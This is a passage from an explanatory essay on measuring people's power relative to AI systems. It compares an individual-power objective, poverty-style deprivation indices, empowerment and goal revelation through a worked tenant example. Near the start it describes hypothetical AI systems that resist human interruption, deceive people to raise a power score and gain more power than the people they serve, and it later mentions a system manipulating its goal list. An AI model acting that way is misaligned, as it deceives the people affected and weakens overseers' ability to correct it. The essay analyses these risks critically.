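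So the more helpful the system estimates itself to be, the less it accepts interruption, and it bases that estimate on its own world model. People are especially likely to want to pause a system when they think its model is wrong, which is also when its estimate of its own value deserves the least trust. Heitzig and Potham list accepting human correction among the behaviours they expect, but they also warn of "wishful thinking" by systems with convenient, inaccurate world models and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

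The system might also deceive people. In an example from the 2025 version, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they know what to expect of each other, one cooperates and attains her goal a third of the time, while the other defects and always attains his. But if the system convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises aggregate power from −3.3 bits to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for differences between what people believe about each other and what the system's model predicts.

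### More power for people, and still more for the system

*L* includes no penalty for the system's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system trying to empower people might inadvertently gain even more power than the people do. For example, if it does research and shares its findings, only the system may be able to understand some of them.

The 2025 version includes a simple model of this. The system opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls a separate feature of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The system gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would only delay opening the next box. If every box holds ten switches and she can read three labels in each, after ten boxes she controls 30 features and the system controls 70.

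In this model the system has no use for its 70 switches. If the next box opened only after someone flipped the unreadable switches in the last one, the system would flip them. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem when people gain power too. But an analyst can't use *L* or P to track the power gap, since both would rise with every box.

### What changed from the 2025 version

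The largest change is in what people expect of the AI system. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had the system model each person as expecting it to take the worst action it hadn't ruled out by a commitment. They said they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it was realistic. The assumption affects how the person acts, but her probabilities of attaining her goals still depend on what the system actually does.

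Suppose that an AI system grants Ana's every request but has promised nothing. Under the 2025 assumption, she expects every request to fail, so she has no reason to prefer any of them and picks at random. She gets what she wants a quarter of the time, and her power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. A binding promise would raise it to 2 bits without changing how the system responds to any request.

The 2026 paper lets the modeller specify how people behave, including how they adapt to the system's past conduct. A tenant who has seen the system grant a hundred requests can now expect it to grant the next one. This is more realistic, but it gives less weight to the possibility that the system will stop granting requests tomorrow. Neither version measures that insecurity directly. The 2025 version represents it only as caution on Ana's part, so a tenant who makes the right request out of habit would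 still get a high score.

Among the smaller changes, the 2026 paper leaves the value of ξ open, whereas the 2025 version fixed it at 1. The 2025 version also had the system ask for confirmation twice in the example with 10% errors, because the formula left one round of questions out of the discount.

The 2025 version reported an experiment, while the 2026 paper is purely theoretical. In a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The system wasn't given her goal and counted every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The experiment shows that a system trained with the measure can learn to help in a world with one person and few possible goals. It doesn't test the rule for weighing people against each other or any of the less welcome behaviours.

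### Choosing the goals

Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as goal-agnostic, and it does avoid guessing what any individual wants. It also makes many value judgements visible as parameters, which is better than hiding them in a training process. But someone still has to choose which goals to include, and that choice matters a great deal because every included goal counts equally, so Ana's goal of having heating counts no more than a neighbour's goal of seeing her evicted.

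The measure also depends on how the modeller divides up the goals. Suppose the modeller splits "repair made" into ten goals, one for each day on which the repair could happen. A clerk who lets Ana choose the day but refuses everything else then gives her log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Under the original list, a clerk who grants all four outcomes gives her only 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham recognise this risk of distortion and manipulation. They hope to derive the goal family from what language models have learned about the goals people commonly have, without collecting data on individuals. Nobody would then have to write the list by hand, but whoever trains the language model and decides how to extract goals from it would control the choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of its goal family. If it could influence the list, it could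 raise everybody's score by adding goals that are easy to attain.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, which avoids having to choose goals. Ana could then attain five goals with the clerk, counting her starting state, and 17 with the AI system, one for each account setting plus the starting state. By this version of the measure, her power rises from 2.3 to 4.1 bits when the system takes over her flat.

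## Counting what people lack: multidimensional deprivation indices

When a measure adds up everything Ana can bring about, her account settings raise her score and can make up for losses elsewhere. Poverty researchers usually avoid this, because owning a second radio doesn't reduce a family's need for clean water. They list a few essentials, set a minimum for each, and count how many minimums a person falls short of. Having more than the minimum of any essential doesn't change the count.

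Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set out the now-standard version of this method. More than forty governments use official indices of this kind, according to *Multidimensional Poverty and the AF method* by the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), the research centre that Alkire leads. Alkire and Foster cite Anand and Sen's suggestion that monitoring a few deprivations may be easier than monitoring a long list of attainments. For example, nobody could list everything Ana might do with her life, but a tenants' association could probably agree in an evening on four things the office must be able to do for her.

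A deprivation count also differs from Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, under which tiny gains to a hundred tenants could outweigh one tenant's loss of her last remaining choice. If the hundred tenants are already above every minimum, their gains don't change the count.

### Two kinds of cutoff

The method needs data on every dimension for the same person, because it identifies people with several shortfalls at once. It has six steps.

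1. Choose the dimensions. For the tenants, these are the four outcomes.
2. Set a *deprivation cutoff* for each dimension, the level below which a person counts as deprived in it. Here a tenant is deprived of an outcome if she can't get it by asking.
3. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give each outcome 1/4.
4. Add up the weights of the dimensions in which a person is deprived. The total is her *deprivation score*.
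5. Set a *poverty cutoff*, the deprivation score from which a person counts as poor overall. Here it is 1/2.
6. Calculate the *headcount ratio* H, which is the share of people who are poor, and the *average intensity* A, which is the average deprivation score among the poor. The *adjusted headcount ratio* is M₀ = H × A.

"Poor" is the method's word. A tenant can be poor in this sense with plenty of money in the bank.

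Before Alkire and Foster, researchers mostly used one of two extreme poverty cutoffs. Under the *union* rule, anyone deprived in at least one dimension counts as poor, which often includes most of the population. Under the *intersection* rule, only people deprived in every dimension count as poor, so someone who lacks everything except good health is excluded. The poverty cutoff can be set at either extreme or anywhere in between.

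Suppose the landlord's AI system treats five tenants differently, so that they lack 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the outcomes. Ana lacks three, since she can get only the outcome that the system selects for her. The deprivation scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three tenants reach the poverty cutoff. So H = 3/5 = 0.6, A = (0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.75, and M₀ = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. This equals 9/20, because the poor tenants have 9 of the 20 deprivations that five tenants could have.

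If the tenant who lacks two outcomes now loses a third, H stays at 0.6 because she was already counted as poor, but A rises to 0.83 and M₀ to 0.5. The main reason to prefer M₀ to H is that it rises when a poor person loses another outcome. Alkire and Foster (2009) made the same argument in a memo to Coneval, a Mexican body that was choosing a poverty measure.

M₀ responds unevenly to losses among people who aren't poor. It doesn't change if the tenant who lacks nothing loses one outcome, but it rises by 0.10, to 0.55, if the tenant who lacks one outcome loses a second, because she becomes poor and both her losses then count.

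M₀ does let a gain offset a loss, but only among the deprivations of the poor. If the tenant who lacks everything regained one outcome and the tenant who lacks two lost one, all three poor tenants would lack three and M₀ would still be 0.45. So an analyst who wants to give priority to the very worst off needs a different formula.

M₀ also doesn't measure how far below a cutoff someone falls. When the data are numbers with a natural zero, as attainment probabilities are, Alkire and Foster multiply M₀ by G, the average shortfall as a fraction of the cutoff. If the cutoff for a repair is a 0.9 chance of getting it, a poor tenant whose requests work half the time has a gap of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9, or about 0.44, while one whose requests never work has a gap of 1.

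Alkire and Foster show that axioms adapted from Pattanaik and Xu lead to this way of counting, so M₀ can serve as a measure of "unfreedom". Pattanaik and Xu's objection that counting is naive is weaker here, provided that someone has chosen dimensions of roughly equal importance. The account settings are not counted because nobody included them among the dimensions.

### Reading off who lacks what

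To divide M₀ among the outcomes, we need to know which ones each tenant lacks. Suppose the tenant who lacks two can't get a repair or a settlement. Ana can't get a repair, a settlement or a lease transfer, and the last tenant can't get any of the outcomes. The tenant who lacks only one can't get a lease transfer, but she isn't poor, so we don't count her loss.

| Outcome | Share of tenants who are poor and lack it | Contribution to M₀ | Percentage of M₀ |
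|---|---|---|---|
| Repair made | 0.6 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Dispute settled | 0.6 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Lease transferred | 0.4 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Lease ended | 0.2 | 0.05 | 11% |

Each contribution is the share in the second column times the weight of 1/4, and the contributions add up to 0.45. H can't be split into contributions this way.

M₀ can also be broken down by group, because a population's M₀ is the average of its groups' values, weighted by group size. If a clerk still handled the two tenants who aren't poor and the AI system handled the other three, M₀ would be 0 for the clerk's tenants and 0.75 for the system's. That would be a good reason to investigate the system, but it wouldn't prove that the system caused the difference, because the landlord might have given it the hardest cases.

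Alkire and Foster tried the method on a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, using income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling. They counted anyone deprived in at least two of these as poor. Hispanic people made up 20% of the sample and 38% of those below the income poverty line, but 47% of those who were poor on this measure. Gaps in schooling and insurance accounted for about two-thirds of M₀ for Hispanic people, while income contributed most for African Americans. Income figures alone would have understated deprivation among Hispanic people and shown little about how the two groups differed.

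Places with similar totals can also have different problems. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* compares Ziguinchor, a region of Senegal, with Barisal in Bangladesh. M₀ was roughly the same in both, but child deaths contributed most to it in Ziguinchor, while poor nutrition contributed much more in Barisal.

### The global index

Those regional figures come from the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with OPHI. The index is M₀ with ten indicators and a poverty cutoff of one third. The two health indicators and two education indicators each have a weight of 1/6, and the six indicators of living standards, such as electricity and cooking fuel, each have a weight of 1/18. Someone deprived in both health indicators or in all six living standards therefore counts as poor.

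According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries (18.9%) are poor on this measure. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is 51.4%. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update on a like-for-like basis. Nearly a third of that increase came from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey. Of the 89 countries with trend data, 33 have halved their index in under 15 years.

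The global index mostly records functionings, meaning what people actually do or are, rather than the options they have. A household with an undernourished adult counts as deprived in nutrition whatever the cause, and a household that cooks with wood counts as deprived even if it could switch to gas. The drinking-water indicator comes closer to measuring an option, because it depends on whether improved water is within a 30-minute round trip on foot. Inferring a lack of options from a lack of achievements is reasonable for acute poverty, since few parents who could feed their children choose not to. The same inference would be much riskier with AI, because someone who lets an assistant write all her letters may have lost the ability to write them or may just dislike writing them.

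Everyone in a household also gets the same score, so the index can't show that one member has power over another.

### Comparing two people in one household

The closest existing model of a power gap is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which collects data on individuals within a household. The US government commissioned it to find out whether Feed the Future, its programme on farming and hunger, was empowering women. Empowerment here means roughly the ability to make important choices about one's own life, not channel capacity. Interviewers separately question the main woman and the main man in each household about five equally weighted domains (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013, *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*).

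| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Production | Input in farming decisions; autonomy in those decisions |
| Resources | Owning assets; buying, selling or transferring them; access to credit and decisions about it |
| Income | Control over how income is used |
| Leadership | Belonging to a group; comfort with speaking in public |
| Time | Workload; satisfaction with leisure time |

Each indicator has its own cutoff, and indicators in the same domain share that domain's weight equally. A person's score is the weighted share of indicators in which she reaches the cutoff, and she counts as empowered if her score is at least 0.8.

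Several of these indicators come closer to measuring people's options than anything in the global index does. A respondent has adequate input in farming decisions if she takes part in at least two kinds of decision, or feels she could take part to a reasonable extent if she wanted to. If a wife manages the money because her husband finds it boring, but he could have a say whenever he liked, both count as having adequate input. Joint decisions count as much as sole ones. For the autonomy indicator, respondents rate how far they act to avoid trouble, to avoid other people's disapproval, and because they think it is right. To count as autonomous, their third motive must outweigh the other two.

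The second part of the index, the *Gender Parity Index*, compares the two people. A woman has parity if she is empowered or if her score is at least as high as the man's. Otherwise her shortfall is the percentage by which her score is below his. Then

Gender Parity Index = 1 − (share of women without parity × their average shortfall).

Suppose that in four households out of ten the woman scores 0.6 and the man 0.8, and that the women in the other six have parity. Each of the four women falls short of the man's score by 0.2/0.8, or 25%, so the index is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9. A couple who both score 0.3 also have parity, so the index makes sense only alongside the women's own scores.

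Alkire and colleagues piloted the survey in parts of Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda in 2011. Between 85% and 91% of women in each country reached the cutoff for owning assets. The figures for input in farming decisions varied more, from 52% in Guatemala to 70% in Bangladesh and 93% in Uganda. But 45% of the Guatemalan women did no farming, and Alkire and colleagues warn that people who earn their living in other ways can look disempowered because the survey has no questions about their work. Part of the difference between countries may therefore come from the questionnaire.

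The validation results are mixed. When a husband and wife answered the same question about who makes a decision, their answers matched exactly in only 43% of cases and contradicted each other in 28%, even though both ought to know the facts. The theory behind the autonomy questions predicts three correlations between the answers. All three appeared in Bangladesh, two in Uganda and only one in Guatemala, though Alkire and colleagues advise caution about the Guatemalan and Ugandan data on these questions. More reassuringly, the ten indicators weren't correlated closely enough to be redundant.

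Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues later built a version for evaluating individual projects, described in *Development of the project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* (2019). It replaces the five domains with three kinds of agency: intrinsic, instrumental and collective. Several researchers worked on both versions, so even experts don't regard one list of domains as final.

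### A parity index for a tenant and an AI system

An index for AI could copy the pairing by comparing each person with the system that makes decisions about her, on a short list of things that matter to her, instead of comparing an average person with an average machine. It could also copy the rule that a person with enough power counts as having parity, however much power the other party has.

In the five-tenant example, let each tenant's score be the share of the four outcomes she can get. The system could select any of the four, so it scores 1. The two tenants who aren't poor have parity, and the other three fall short of the system by 50%, 75% and 100%, or 75% on average. The parity index is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55.

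This is exactly 1 − M₀. Whenever the system can get everything on the list, a tenant's shortfall from the system equals her shortfall from the list, so comparing her with the system adds no information to the deprivation count. The index also wouldn't change if the system went on to manage every flat in the city, because its score can't exceed 1. The same cap applies to a farmer's husband, but his power is unlikely to be far above the questionnaire's maximum.

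Other parts of the design depend on the two parties being alike. A man and a woman on the same farm can both own a cow, borrow money and lack sleep. Nobody knows what it would mean for tenancy software to be satisfied with its leisure time, and if an analyst drops such questions, only the dimensions on which people and software are alike remain. Each woman can also be compared with a man in her household, although the Gender Parity Index has to leave out households without one. Pairing is harder with an AI system, which may make decisions about thousands of people, some of whom may not know that it exists.

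No published index seems to use the Alkire–Foster method to measure the power of AI systems and of the people they affect. Other uses of the method include Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index and the women's index, according to OPHI.

### Weights, cutoffs and the list

Critics of these indices often object that the weights and cutoffs are arbitrary. Gallegos et al. (2017) observe that how counting measures rank populations typically depends on choices of method. For the women's index, for example, the US Agency for International Development picked five domains that reflected the priorities of its farming programmes and fixed their weights in advance. The researchers then chose indicators and cutoffs to fit.

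The choice of cutoff and weights can greatly change the share of people counted as poor. Alkire and Foster applied their method to 19,752 Indonesian adults, using household spending, body mass index and schooling. They found that 57.7% were poor under the union rule and 3.9% under the intersection rule. With equal weights, 22.5% had deprivations that made up at least half of the total weight. That share rose to 34.6% when spending counted for half of the weight.

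Alkire and Foster concede that any set of deprivation cutoffs is "somewhat arbitrary". They regard weights as value judgements that the public should be able to see and dispute, and they recommend repeating the calculation with nearby values. In their American example, Hispanic people had the highest M₀, followed by African Americans and then white people, at every poverty cutoff from one to four deprivations.

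They also prove that M₀ is never higher in building A than in building B, whatever the poverty cutoff, if the share of tenants with at least a given number of deprivations is never higher in A and is lower for at least one number. This is a good defence of rankings, but it doesn't help someone who needs the figure itself, such as a regulator with a fixed limit, because the figure still depends on the cutoff. For our five tenants, M₀ ranges from 0.5 under the union rule to 0.2 under the intersection rule.

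Insensitivity above the cutoffs is harder to defend if the aim is to detect a gradual loss of influence. If an AI system takes one outcome away from each of a hundred tenants in a building, every tenant has a deprivation score of 0.25, but nobody is poor and M₀ is zero. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such small, widespread losses. Using the union rule would raise M₀ to 0.25, and Alkire and Foster recommend that rule when every dimension is essential, as with human rights. An analyst can also publish the share of all people, poor or not, who lack each outcome. Neither remedy would detect relative disempowerment, because people could stay above every minimum.

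Self-reports raise a different problem, because people adapt to what they have. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that answers can also be affected by a respondent's mood, the order of the questions or a relative listening in. They keep self-reports because they consider empowerment too personal to measure without asking, but combine them with more objective questions. For instance, they ask about group membership as well as comfort with speaking in public. Answers to the more objective questions also need interpreting. A 23-year-old woman in Bangladesh told interviewers that she had no interest in joining a group, explaining, "I am a woman; I only do the work of [the] household". The index records that she belongs to no group, but not whether she would have wanted to join one if she had grown up somewhere else.

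An analyst could partly avoid the problem in Ana's case by sending the office test requests and recording the results, which wouldn't depend on what she has learned to expect. The analyst would still need a list of things to request, and robustness tests usually don't vary the list. Suppose the landlord persuades the analyst to add four more dimensions, all covering things every tenant can already do, such as changing the colours on the account page. With equal weights, Ana now lacks three things out of eight. Her deprivation score falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so she no longer counts as poor. Only the tenant who can't get any of the original outcomes still does, and M₀ drops from 0.45 to 0.1, even though the office grants no more requests than before.

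## Does a measure have to say which goals count?

The landlord could improve the index without granting any more requests because the index needed a list of what matters, and the landlord helped to write it. Supporters of empowerment would rather have no list, so that nobody imposes values on Ana or has to redo the list when she changes her mind. Empowerment also takes less information to measure than individual power, which also requires a goal family and a model of Ana's behaviour.

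Myers and colleagues add in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people's intentions are hard to infer and that an assistant pursuing a slightly wrong version of them can do serious harm. This objection is weaker against individual power, which counts goals a person might have and doesn't require inferring which one she has.

The argument for a list of goals is that some influence is useless, and a measure can't distinguish it from useful influence without information about what people might want. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalized this dispute in a set of theorems that connect empowerment to individual power through a third quantity and show how much the three can differ.

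### What an observer learns

Suppose someone watches what happens to Ana's flat without knowing which of the four outcomes she wants. If all four are equally likely, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. With the clerk in charge, the result shows exactly what she wanted. With the AI system in charge, the result is always the same, so the observer learns nothing. *Goal revelation* is the average number of bits that an observer of the course of events learns about which goal a person was pursuing:

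Rev(*s*) = I(*G*; *T*) = H(*G*) − H(*G* | *T*),

where *G* is her goal and *T* is the whole sequence of states, starting from *s*. With *N* equally likely goals, it can't exceed log₂ *N*.

Goal revelation can be low for two reasons. First, people with different goals may act alike, as when tenants learn that the office handles only repairs and so request a repair whatever they actually want. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit. Second, people may act differently but get the same result, as in Ana's case with the AI system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the observer's remaining uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainty from these two sources. An analyst who can separate them knows whether to examine the tenants' habits or the office.

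### From attainable goals to influence

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B(*s*) ≤ I(*G*; *T*) ≤ I(*A* → *T*) ≤ E(*s*)

B is a lower bound computed from individual power, I(*G*; *T*) is goal revelation, I(*A* → *T*) is the *directed information* that a person's actual behaviour generates, and E is empowerment.

**The floor is at most goal revelation.** An observer can guess Ana's goal by checking which goal came true. If she attains her goals 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can remain about a thing they usually guess correctly. Let *c* = 2^I/*N*, where I is individual power. This is the average, over the goal family, of her attainment probabilities raised to the power ζ. Then

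B = log₂ *N* − H(*c*) − (1 − *c*) log₂(*N* − 1),

where H(*c*) is the entropy of an event with probability *c*. B is zero if *c* is below 1/*N*, the success rate of a random guess. This step assumes that all *N* goals are equally likely, that no course of events satisfies two of them, and that none is already satisfied at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive another floor, for overlapping goals, which analysts could estimate from usage logs.

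**Goal revelation is at most directed information.** The AI system doesn't know Ana's goal, so the goal can affect events only through her actions. But she also reacts to events, so her actions can match them without influencing them, as when someone watches a lottery draw and writes down the winning number. Directed information excludes such matches by counting, at each step, only how much her actions so far improve an observer's prediction of the next state, given all the earlier states. James Massey proved in 1990 that, even with feedback, a channel's outputs can't reveal more about a message than the directed information from its inputs to its outputs. Here the message is Ana's goal, the inputs are her actions and the outputs are the states.

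**Directed information is at most empowerment.** Empowerment, in the version used here, is the highest directed information that any way of behaving could generate. Ana's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so the directed information it generates can't exceed her empowerment.

The theorem covers a fixed number of steps, during which the person keeps one goal and everyone can see the full state. The AI system's response may depend only on the current state. The person doesn't have to act well, but if the analyst uses a model of her behaviour, the result holds for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

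We can test the floor on the careless clerk, who mixes up repairs and settlements one time in ten. With ζ = 1, *c* is 0.9 and the floor is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. Goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are also 0.53 bits, so all the quantities in the chain are equal. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the floor falls to 0.30 bits. It still holds, but it is looser because squaring 0.9 understates Ana's success rate.

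Her individual power in this example is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, which is more than her empowerment. Only the floor has to stay below empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational. An analyst therefore can't treat the two as estimates of the same quantity, even though both are in bits.

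### Nine bits of nothing

The chain runs in only one direction. High attainment guarantees high goal revelation, which guarantees high empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about attainment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person standing in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. She has three steps, and her goal is to enter one of the rooms. A robot either makes the switches work and keeps the doors shut, or lets the doors open and disables the switches.

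| What responds to her | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With working switches, she can flip any one of the seven or wait, which gives her eight choices, or 3 bits, at each step. With working doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits (log₂ 13). Her choice of room accounts for 2 bits, and the other 1.70 come from her choice of when to enter, if at all, which is not part of any goal.

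A robot that maximised her empowerment would leave the doors shut. The margin of 5.30 bits grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. Ana's 16 settings are a smaller version of the same case, with 4 bits of empowerment in stage two and no goal revelation.

Supporters of goal-free measures can partly answer this by measuring what people actually influence. Someone who wants to enter a room will keep trying the doors and leave the switches alone, so her behaviour generates no directed information. The measure would therefore rank the two cases correctly without a list of goals, because her actions already reflect what she wants. But if she flips the switches out of boredom, her score rises although she is no closer to entering any room. A low score would also still be ambiguous, as it was for the person who eats the same lunch every day.

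### The wrong result every time

Directed information has a different problem when a system responds to people consistently but wrongly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface for a person with two possible goals. It delivers what she asks for 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way whichever goal she has. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns one bit when the interface succeeds and nothing when it fails.

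Suppose the interface swaps the two results, so that a request for a repair brings a settlement and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from the result, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But her chance of attaining her goal falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls with it, from 0.53 bits (at ζ = 1) to zero. Directed information and empowerment don't change, because her requests still determine the result as reliably as before.

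The same argument works for any number of goals and any rearrangement that gives every goal the wrong result, provided the original interface never delivered a goal by mistake. So no formula based only on goal revelation could guarantee that people can get what they want.

The zero holds only while Ana keeps asking for what she wants. If she noticed the swap, she could ask for the opposite and again succeed 90% of the time, so the example is less damaging to the information measures than it looks. If the interface swapped the results at random each time, the result would no longer reveal her goal, and those measures would fall too. They therefore miss only consistent scrambling, which people have some chance of figuring out. But figuring it out takes practice, which a tenant may not get if she needs to end her lease only once.

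Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already encountered this problem with keyboards in *First Contact* (2022). Shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information keypresses carry about characters, since each key still types exactly one character, but it makes the keyboard very hard to use. They assume that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, so they also measure how closely a user's commands depend on the current situation, which doesn't require a list of goals. The sum of the two amounts is the mutual information between the command and the pair of states before and after it.

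Reddy and colleagues tested this score on 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games through various keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces. The average rank correlation between the score and task success was 0.43. In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score also had the highest success. They then used the score to train an interface for 12 people using a deliberately distorted mouse. In less than 30 minutes, the interface learned to help them reach their targets faster than a random interface did.

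This is good evidence that a goal-free score can be useful. A correlation of 0.43 is moderate, though, and the conditions were favourable. Everyone was trying to complete a task, so they had little reason to spend time on anything like Ana's settings. The method also relies on confused people behaving erratically, so a tenant who calmly fills in the same form every month and always gets the wrong thing would look like a satisfied user.

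### How often the measures agree

Carefully built examples show that measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take any of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted.

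On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice empowerment. Noise in the outcomes hid most of what the observer failed to learn. People with different goals chose the same action in about a third of the states, but this reduced goal revelation by only 0.138 bits on average.

The team ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on as many pairs of states as they disagree on. The correlation averaged 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. A correlation of 0.58 means that roughly 79% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

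Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The misses were also small, since the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

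However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches to inflate empowerment. The person also knows which action is best for each goal, so no interface is scrambled. Adding either problem could reduce the relevant agreement to zero. Even without them, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 in worlds with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A tenancy office has far more outcomes and actions than these worlds, as well as many useless switches.

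### Values hidden in the description

The best reply for goal-free measures is still to describe the world coarsely, with a sensor that registers only what happens to Ana's flat. This is a normal use of the method. Salge and colleagues explain that *Empowerment* allows a designer to choose a location sensor for an agent that should focus on moving around, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) likewise lets an agent consider only part of what it senses.

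The analyst has to choose how to describe the world's states, because no neutral description is available. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so all situations get the same score. Under that description, an office that logged Ana's requests but ignored them would leave her with as much empowerment as one that granted them. If the description has only one state, everybody's empowerment is zero. In a world with continuous quantities and no noise, empowerment can be infinite, so the analyst has to assume some level of noise to get a meaningful number. Salge and colleagues list the right level of detail as an open research question.

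But in a one-step world without noise, choosing a description can be the same as choosing the goals. Suppose an analyst sorts the states into groups and records only which group the world ends up in. Ana's empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of groups she can reach. If the analyst instead makes each group a goal, her individual power is the logarithm of the same number. Leaving the settings out of the description therefore involves the same judgement as leaving them out of the goal family.

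*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) comes closest to showing how a computer could choose the description without relying on anyone's values. It studies agents that learn many different behaviours, each with a recognisable effect on the future. The agents keep only the features of a state that help to identify which behaviour led there, or what different behaviours could lead to next. For example, an agent in a maze can ignore the colour of the walls because it doesn't affect where the agent can go. This method requires no reward function, and in tests with very noisy observations, the resulting descriptions helped agents earn substantially more reward on later tasks.

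In Ana's case, this method would make things worse. In stage two, she controls the settings but not the outcome, so a description based on her control would keep the settings and drop the outcome, which is what the AI system took from her. The method also treats two states as equivalent if they differ only in which button does what. This is useful for an agent that knows the buttons have been swapped and so still presses the right one. A person who doesn't know would get the wrong result, and the description wouldn't show the difference.

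The mathematics of goal-free assistance can also contain a list of goals. Myers and colleagues assume an even spread of rewards in their proof, which amounts to a goal family containing every state, much like the one that brought Ana's settings back into individual power.

### Whoever writes the list

So somebody has to say which goals count, whether in a list or in the specification of a sensor. A list has the advantage that the people affected can read it. Ana can see that "repair made" is missing and complain, but few tenants could find the same omission in a sensor's specification.

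But even an honest person can skew a readable list by choosing which reasonable goals to include. Suppose a landlord is considering two AI systems. System A grants any request for a repair or a settlement but never changes a lease. System B transfers or ends any lease on request but never arranges repairs or settles disputes. A tenants' association and the landlord each list the three outcomes they think matter most.

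| Who wrote the list | Goals on it | Ana's power with A | Ana's power with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' association | Repair, settlement, lease ended | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Landlord | Settlement, lease transferred, lease ended | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two lists give opposite rankings, even though both come from the same four outcomes and neither contains anything silly or splits one goal into many. With all four outcomes on the list, the systems tie at 1 bit each.

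As with Foster's effective freedom, the ranking can stay the same under every list only if one system grants everything the other does. This condition holds between the clerk and either system, but not between A and B. An analyst comparing A and B could publish their scores under several lists, written by people with different interests, to show how the results disagree. Averaging across the lists would hide the disagreement and require somebody to choose the weights.

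Once people have agreed on a list of goals, empowerment becomes useful again, because the analyst can use the list as its sensor and compare the empowerment score with the score for attainable goals. With the swapped interface, Ana has high empowerment but no attainable goals, so someone could restore her power by explaining how the interface works. With the AI system that ignores her, her empowerment over the four outcomes is also zero, so no explanation would help.

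## Can a person and an AI system share a scale, and is the gap what matters?

An analyst with an agreed list of goals can score what Ana is able to bring about. To measure a power gap, the analyst also needs a comparable score for the AI system.

Goals are easier to compare across agents than satisfaction is. Heitzig and Potham point out that an attainment probability always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate a total by having extremely strong preferences, as a "utility monster" could. A working boiler is also the same goal whoever brings it about, so a half chance of getting it repaired is the same number for a tenant, a landlord and a piece of software. But an analyst's other choices can still make a gap appear or vanish.

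### Goals, clocks and copies

In stage two, Ana can attain one of the four outcomes and the system can attain all four, so it is 2 bits ahead. This comparison uses Ana's goals for both of them. Suppose the analyst instead gives each party its own list, and the system's list counts each combination of an outcome and one of the 16 formats in which it could store its logs as a separate goal. The system then has 64 attainable goals and leads by 6 bits. If the analyst keeps the system's list at the four outcomes and combines each of Ana's outcomes with 32 dinners she can cook, she has 32 attainable goals, or 5 bits, and leads by 3.

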